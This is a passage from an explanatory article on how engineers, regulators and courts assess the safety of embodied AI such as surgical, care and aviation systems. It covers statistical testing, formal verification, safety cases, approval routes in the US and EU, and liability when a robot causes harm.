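Engineers often don't know in advance which cases are dangerous. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how software can use earlier runs to estimate where safe conditions end, then test more heavily around that boundary. Testers still include some ordinary cases because the estimate could be wrong. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a simulated car following another vehicle and on a second system, which DNV identifies as a drone. DNV reports that in both cases the method gave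 tighter limits on the failure rate than ordinary random testing.

The estimate of one in 5,000 could still be badly wrong. If arms are really trapped in one turn in 100, the robot will fail ten times as often as estimated. The 500 turns without a failure when the arm was free are also compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known danger, but it does much less to rule out dangers that nobody thought to include.

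The simulator can be wrong too, as with the catheter robot whose failure predictor worked almost perfectly until the robot entered plastic veins. Engineers can check a simulator by pairing its runs with real ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that such pairing can save up to a quarter of the real trials when the simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. Saving 75 of 300 trials is worthwhile, but a test that needs three billion flight hours would still be impossible with a quarter fewer.

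### Proving what a neural network will do

Instead of sampling inputs, engineers can sometimes prove a statement about all of them. Consider a tiny network that brakes a robot as it approaches a wall:

braking = 10 × the larger of 0 and (4 − distance in metres)

For every distance from 0 to 2 metres, the bracket is at least 2, so the braking is at least 20. This proof covers infinitely many distances, which no number of test runs could do.

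The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its huge table of advice into 45 small neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 internal units. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check rules such as "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, never advise that the way is clear". Each unit can be either off or on, so a network has up to 2^300 combinations to consider, but Reluplex rules out large groups of them at once. The team proved that the networks follow some rules and found inputs that broke others, which developers can use to correct the networks.

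This approach has not scaled to the networks that now control robots. He, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that verification time may grow exponentially with a network's size, and large models have billions of parameters. Faster provers could help with size, but engineers also need a precise statement to prove. They can define "straight ahead" with an angle and a distance, but nobody has an equally exact definition of every camera image that contains an artery.

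Even a correct proof covers only a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. If a faulty sensor shows an approaching aircraft on the wrong side, a network that satisfies every rule may advise turning towards it. Verification is therefore most useful for small parts with well-defined inputs, such as the monitor and backup in runtime assurance.

### Releasing a machine in stages

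A manufacturer can also begin with a small, closely watched release. It might allow 300 operations, then 3,000, then 30,000, and stop after any serious failure. If the first 300 go well, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, the next stage would injure about 30 patients if it ran to the end, but the stopping rule would end it after about 100 operations on average. A staged release limits the harm from an unsafe machine, but some patients may be injured before anyone discovers the problem.

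It also depends on good records, including the number of operations performed, a figure missing from the TruDi injury reports. Some harm appears late, such as a tumour that returns two years after surgery. And if a surgeon steps in whenever the robot struggles, a perfect record shows only that the robot and surgeon are safe together. The manufacturer has to count each of these interventions as a robot failure before removing the surgeon.

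A software update can make the earlier evidence obsolete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software that the claim covers. This rule is reasonable even for a small correction because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The two Amazon drones that switched off their motors in the air had recently received an update.

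### The proposal for "provable probabilistic safety"

He and colleagues propose combining these methods. They argue that nobody can prove a household robot or self-driving car safe in every situation. Developers should instead prove that its average failure rate is below an agreed threshold. They would formally verify the situations simple enough for a proof and use statistics for the rest, where:

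failure rate in tests + simulation error + sampling error + scenario error < threshold

Simulation error is the difference between how the machine behaves in tests and in reality. Sampling error comes from running a limited number of tests. Scenario error comes from testing a different mix of situations than the machine meets in service. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. If the other two errors add up to 0.1%, a billion extra runs can't bring the total below that.

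A test result can become invalid even if the robot stays the same, because the conditions of use can differ from those in the test (distribution shift). For example, a robot that has more trouble turning people with stiff joints could meet a failure threshold of 0.1% in testing, then exceed it in a care home where more residents have stiff joints.

| | Homes where it was tested | New home |
|---|---|---|
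| Share of turns with stiff joints | 1% | 10% |
| Failure rate with stiff joints | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate in other turns | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Average failure rate | 0.03% | 0.21% |

The robot meets the threshold in the first group of homes and misses it by a factor of two in the new group. Even where it passes on average, a person with stiff joints faces a 2% chance of failure on every turn. A fair standard would therefore need a threshold for each vulnerable group as well as for the average.

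Changes to the model after approval are just as difficult. He and colleagues want machines to keep learning from rare failures and developers to prove a lower threshold after each round. But each round produces a new policy, which may fail in situations that the old one handled. *Physical AI* adds that an updated policy may reach states where nobody has checked the simulator, so engineers must also revalidate the simulator. Developers could keep the policy fixed in service and release tested updates a few times a year. This would make the proposal workable, but the system would improve more slowly than it would with continuous learning.

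The proposal's main strength is that it requires developers to quantify each source of error. But "provable" is too strong a word, because past data can't prove what next year's patients will be like.

### A safety case for a robot that turns a patient

A safety case combines test results with design arguments, and the first step is to choose the claim they must support. In a home where 20 residents each need turning eight times a day, a robot would make 160 turns daily. A claim of one serious injury in 10,000 turns would allow about six a year in this home. A better claim is that, with a carer in the room, the robot seriously injures a resident in fewer than one in a million turns.

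Testing this directly would take three million turns without an injury, or about 51 years in one home. A hypothetical case might rely on these arguments instead:

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hands can't press hard enough to injure | A mechanical clutch slips at a set force, whatever the software commands | 1,000 bench tests with deliberately faulty commands |
| The resident can't fall | A padded rail stays up until the turn is complete | Tests with weighted mannequins, including power cuts |
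| The robot turns only suitable residents | A nurse checks daily for fractures, stiff joints and fragile skin | An audit of the nurses' records |
| Someone stops a harmful turn | The resident complains, or the carer notices distress and presses stop | Trials with 60 healthy volunteers |

The assumption most likely to fail is that pain will give a warning before an injury. The volunteers whom the AIREC robot turned could report pain, but a resident with advanced dementia may stay silent, and a carer who has watched hundreds of uneventful turns may be looking elsewhere. The clutch may not prevent the injury either. If engineers set it to a force that healthy volunteers found comfortable, that force could still tear an older person's skin, and two of the four supporting claims would then fail together.

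The developer could test the robot's hands on material that imitates fragile skin and ask nurses to inspect residents' skin after each turn. It could also exclude people who can't report pain until it has better evidence. But these people often need turning most, so excluding them would make the safety claim easier to support but the robot less useful.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

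Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a machine is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Her concern had a precedent in 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. The people involved had widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

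Defenders of safety cases reply that every approval depends on an argument, which critics can attack more easily if it is written down. Haddon-Cave himself recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. Some engineers also require the people who write a safety case to list possible objections and answer each one.

These replies are convincing only if someone has both the motive and the power to reject the case. A reviewer who works for the manufacturer may lack both. An independent team could start from the opposite claim, that the robot will injure someone, and look for ways it could happen. Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, helps with this. As *Physical AI* describes it, analysts ask what would happen if the controller left out a command, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied it for too long. For a robot that turns patients,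 the list of hazards to check would include "pushes the shoulder before turning the knee", the order that hurt AIREC's volunteers. The method can't guarantee a complete list, but it has analysts looking for harm from the start.

### Safer than whom?

No machine is perfectly safe, so whether one is safe enough depends on the alternative. According to the National Academies report, people tolerate different levels of risk in different contexts, even for the same aircraft. A surgical robot could be compared with the average surgeon, the best surgeon or the one who is available.

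Surgeons leave tumour at the edge of the cut in about 5.5% of partial kidney removals. The other two rates in this table are invented for illustration. The last column gives the number of consecutive clean operations needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the robot does better.

| Comparison | Tumour left behind | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best surgeon in the country | 1% | 299 |
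| Average surgeon | 5.5% | 53 |
| The only surgeon available, who rarely does this operation | 15% | 19 |

After 60 clean operations, the robot would pass a comparison with the average surgeon or the available surgeon, but not with the best surgeon. The robot tested on artificial kidneys completed eight clean removals, which would be too few to pass any of the three comparisons.

Aviation requires a far higher level of safety. The National Academies report gives a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. Showing that a system matches that rate would take about 27 million flights without a fatal accident. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that human surgeons, by contrast, fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

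Comparing a robot with the average clinician is reasonable if the robot would replace clinicians across a whole health system, but the comparison can mislead if the robot gets the easier patients. There is also good reason to require the robot to be safer than the average clinician by some margin, because a fault in shared software can injure patients in many hospitals at once, whereas one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

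Requiring a robot to beat the best surgeon protects patients who could reach that surgeon, but it could leave everyone else with a worse option than the robot. In an emergency, the robot should therefore be compared with the person available, just as Autoland should be compared with an unconscious pilot. For planned surgery, the comparison should include a specialist in another city if the patient can safely travel.

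This standard can also be abused. A care home could cut its night staff, then justify using an unsafe lifting robot by arguing that nobody else is there to help. Regulators should therefore compare the robot with the staff a home could reasonably employ. They should also repeat the comparison when circumstances change, for example when an aircraft with two healthy pilots on board uses Autoland.

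## What do regulators require, and who answers for a failure?

Even if a machine outperforms the available staff or pilots, a company must meet legal requirements before selling it. These requirements differ between aircraft, medical devices and household robots.

| Approval route | Uncertainty | Failure detection | Human control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI proposal | Data must represent the whole operating domain | Monitoring in service | Training, alerts and a workable override | Draft |
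| FAA aircraft approval | Evidence agreed for each project | Existing aircraft safety rules | Existing rules on pilots and automation | In use |
| US device clearance | Comparison with an older device | Guidance on sensor faults in closed-loop devices | Tests with intended users | In use |
| European device law | Clinical evaluation and risk analysis | Alarms, and follow-up after sale | Tests with intended users | In use |
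| ISO 13482 for personal-care robots | The maker's risk assessment | Limits on force and speed | Stop controls and a clear interface | In use, with a revision drafted |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A defined task and movement space | Records of safety decisions | People can correct the machine | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |

### Europe's draft rules for AI in aviation

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists a person or acts under a person's supervision. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main subjects.

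AI assurance is the evidence that a system works safely throughout its operating domain. For learned components, much of this evidence concerns data. EASA's 2024 concept paper, on which the proposal builds, suggests dividing the operating domain into small boxes and checking the data and the network's behaviour in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). If a landing camera's domain has ten conditions, such as haze and sun angle, and developers split each into five bands, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, boxes. A million images would leave almost 90% of them empty, even if no two images shared a box. Developers can merge boxes, but then they have to show that the network behaves consistently across each merged box.

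EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on data it has never seen. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that tests alone can't meet these objectives.

EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A camera-based landing system that hands over control 30 seconds before touchdown could fail that test. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the ethics objectives include privacy, bias and the risk that people lose their skills, which is an old concern of Bainbridge's about operators who only watch.

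Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that companies would also have to monitor performance in service and keep records, and that their systems could not keep learning during operation. Monitoring over many flights can reveal a gradual decline, but it can't replace a warning when something goes wrong during a flight, so EASA's human-factors guidance also covers alerts and recovery.

EASA also limits how dangerous a learned component's failure may be. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level based on the worst likely effect of a fault: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will initially accept no learned components at A or B, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. This protection depends on a correct rating. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major",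 which corresponds to level C, so a learned controller with the same mistaken rating could have qualified for acceptance.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, which conflicts with Level 2. The association has good reason to distrust an override that pilots can't use in practice. But taken literally, its position would also rule out an AI version of the collision-avoidance system that recovers a fighter jet when its pilot is unconscious.

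Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had not responded to them or issued a second proposal planned for 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The second proposal will fit the general requirements into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft and drones. EASA also published a draft third issue of its concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the paper to AI that learns by trial and error, AI based on written rules and logic, and Level 3 systems that may operate with no person present. Approvals could take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

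### The US approach and a joint standard

The FAA starts with individual projects and applies its existing rules unless they prove inadequate. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data and test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would be enough. The project needed only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

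The FAA also uses project-specific conditions for automation more generally. In October 2026, it proposed conditions for an automatic take-off system on Embraer's E195-E2 airliner (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). These cover how much runway the aircraft needs, allowing for variation in the speed at which it raises its nose.

This method bases the rules on real systems, but a company can't easily predict what evidence the FAA will accept. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that this uncertainty is a barrier to bringing products to market. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first approvals will focus on fixed models.

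A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that both regulators could accept. Its first issue covers only fixed networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C, and leaves out human factors, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A developer could therefore follow it without showing that a pilot can take over in time. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December for both the standard and a separate report on human factors.

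The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network. It wants evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The objection is convincing because a careful process can still produce a network that mistakes a strip cleared of snow for the whole runway. But measurements of the finished network also depend on test data, so the process for selecting those data still matters.

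### Medical devices in the United States

Most surgical robots reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective and that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question. It can often do this without a clinical trial.

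The process suits a slightly improved da Vinci, but not a robot like SRT-H, which chooses which tube to cut. With a da Vinci the surgeon makes that choice, so the older device provides no comparison for how often the software will choose wrongly. A robot that makes this choice would probably need one of the FDA's routes for novel devices, either De Novo classification, which is for devices of low or moderate risk, or premarket approval, which is the strictest and usually requires clinical trials.

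A company normally needs a new clearance for any change to a cleared device that could significantly affect safety. But under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan must describe the changes, the tests each one must pass and the risks. For example, the maker of a catheter robot might agree in advance to retrain its failure detector on recordings from new hospitals, and to release a new version only if it catches at least 95% of failures with at most 5% false alarms.

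Such a plan lets the maker correct a weakness quickly, but if the maker keeps testing new versions on the same recordings, an inadequate one could pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The plan should therefore require fresh test data or limit the number of attempts.

In 2023, the FDA issued guidance on devices with closed-loop control, which adjust treatment according to a measurement of the body, such as blood pressure. It recommends planning for lost or misleading sensor signals, defining a fallback and considering whether users will become complacent. The problems it addresses closely match what went wrong with some insulin pumps. The guidance is not binding, and it probably doesn't cover a surgical robot that steers by camera.

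Once a device is on sale, the FDA can order its maker to collect safety data. The TruDi injury reports show why such data matter. According to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), a paper from the think tank Paragon Institute, the FDA describes its power to order data collection as limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

### Medical devices in Europe

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies review most devices above the lowest risk class. Makers must provide a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. They can rely on data from an equivalent device, but for the riskiest devices they usually need their own clinical investigation.

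The same device can face different levels of scrutiny in Europe and the United States. European law puts closed-loop systems in its highest class, Class III, if their built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. In 2019, the FDA created a category that allows many automated insulin controllers into its middle class, under special requirements. The European classification gives more weight to the risk that a wrong measurement will lead directly to a wrong dose, while the American one makes it easier to improve a type of device that already has a large safety record.

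Regulators are also trying to agree on common principles. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), addresses human oversight at every stage, from planning a device to withdrawing it from use.

### Robots for care and the home

ISO 13482, a voluntary international standard from 2014, covers personal-care robots that are not medical devices. These include mobile servants, wearable robots that assist movement, and robots that carry people. Makers who follow it assess hazards such as harmful contact, instability and wrong autonomous decisions, then reduce the risks with measures such as force limits and protective stops. A draft revision extends the standard to service robots more generally.

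A protective stop is a poor safeguard for a humanoid that must keep moving its legs to stay upright, because cutting the power makes it fall. An ISO group is working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. It addresses robots in industrial workplaces, where an employer can keep untrained people at a distance. A robot in a home might fall on a child or the person it is helping, so meeting the industrial standard would not be enough.

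Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which will be legally binding, a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The maker needs an outside assessment if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a network that the maker trained and then froze before sale.

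This rule gives makers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. Suppose a learned policy moves a feeding robot's spoon, while a conventional circuit limits the force. The learned policy may then not need outside assessment, because the circuit performs the safety function. This is sensible for force, which the circuit can measure. But the circuit can't stop the policy from offering food before the person has swallowed, so that risk remains unless the maker recognises choking as a hazard and adds a safeguard for it.

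### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable data and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as the triage of emergency patients.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act put medical devices and machinery in this group.

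For the second group, the Act's high-risk rules focus on products that need an outside assessment, so a low-risk device that its maker assesses alone can fall outside them. The Act also allows changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment, much as the American plans for changing a device do.

For aircraft, the EU has to build the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation law, because they don't apply directly. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. When an AI landing system has to comply therefore depends on when the EU finishes the aviation rules.

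### A robot cuts the wrong duct

Approval doesn't determine who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose that during a gallbladder removal, a robot supervised by a surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it, and the patient needs major repair surgery.

In the United States, where the rules vary by state, the surgeon is liable if a reasonably careful surgeon would have prevented the injury. If this surgeon approved the cut before the duct and artery were both clearly visible, the patient has a strong claim. The claim is much weaker if the surgeon approved the right target and the robot then veered towards the wrong one, leaving the surgeon two seconds to react.

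A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of surgeons it employs, but many American surgeons are independent contractors. The hospital can also be liable for its own mistakes, such as inadequate training. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had to warn hospitals, as well as surgeons, about the robot's dangers. A hospital that has received such a warning will struggle to argue that it didn't know its surgeons needed more training.

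The patient could argue that the maker's design was defective because the robot cut without a second check of the anatomy. In many states, the patient must show that a safer design was feasible, which requires experts and access to the robot's logs. The patient's options also depend on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval, the strictest review. Makers of devices with 510(k) clearance get much less protection. A patient injured by a novel robot with premarket approval could therefore have fewer ways to sue its maker.

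The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older robots remain under the previous rules. Makers are liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not careless, and software counts as a product. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the maker proves otherwise. In most EU countries, makers can still avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

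The surgeon and hospital remain subject to each country's malpractice law, which usually requires proof of carelessness. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The two systems also differ when several parties are at fault. Suppose the damages are 2 million dollars or euros, and a court holds the surgeon 70% responsible and the maker 30%. In American states where each party pays only its own share, the maker owes 600,000 and the surgeon 1.4 million. If the surgeon's insurance covers only 1 million, the patient may never receive the remaining 400,000. Under the EU directive, the surgeon's mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the patient, so the patient can claim the full 2 million from the maker. The maker can then try to recover part of it from the surgeon or hospital.

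### Do human supervisors absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who supervise machines can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system over which they had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention caused the crash, and that Uber had done too little to keep its safety drivers from becoming complacent. Pilots could be blamed in a similar way. The Air Current judges that if the 2025 Autoland flight had ended badly, the pilots would almost certainly have been faulted, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system.

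One reply is that someone has to be accountable, and Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that only people or organisations made up of people can be. Supervisors who faced no consequences would also have less reason to pay attention. Manufacturers sometimes accept liability too, as Boeing did in 2021 for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines crash victims.

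These reasons justify holding supervisors accountable for what they control, but not for everything that happens while they watch. The FAA roadmap states that as automation takes over a task, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics asks what information and abilities a person needs before others can hold them accountable. If accountability depends on these, the surgeon should answer for approving a cut without checking the anatomy, but not for failing to stop a sudden movement within two seconds. Courts will need the robot's logs to tell these cases apart.

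### A care robot sold as a household product

Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. European law counts products that compensate for a disability as medical devices, so an arm sold to feed people with paralysis is one. The same arm sold as a kitchen helper is probably just machinery. The distinction is similar in the United States, where the Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees household products but doesn't approve them before sale.

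The gap matters most for lifting. A company could advertise a humanoid for laundry and heavy boxes, and a family could use it to move a frail parent out of bed. The maker may have tested its grip on cardboard but never on fragile skin. The FDA can consider evidence besides the label, such as company advertisements that show the robot lifting patients, but this is harder if families discover the use themselves.

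The FDA doesn't review every medical device before sale. It classifies powered patient lifts as medical devices but normally exempts them from clearance because they are familiar machines. The exemption doesn't cover fundamentally different technology, so a humanoid that lifts patients should need clearance if its maker sells it for that purpose.

European machinery law partly closes the gap by requiring makers to consider foreseeable misuse. A company that sells a strong humanoid robot to households with older people can easily foresee that someone will ask the robot to lift a person. But the company itself judges whether its precautions are enough, unless the robot falls into a category that needs outside assessment.
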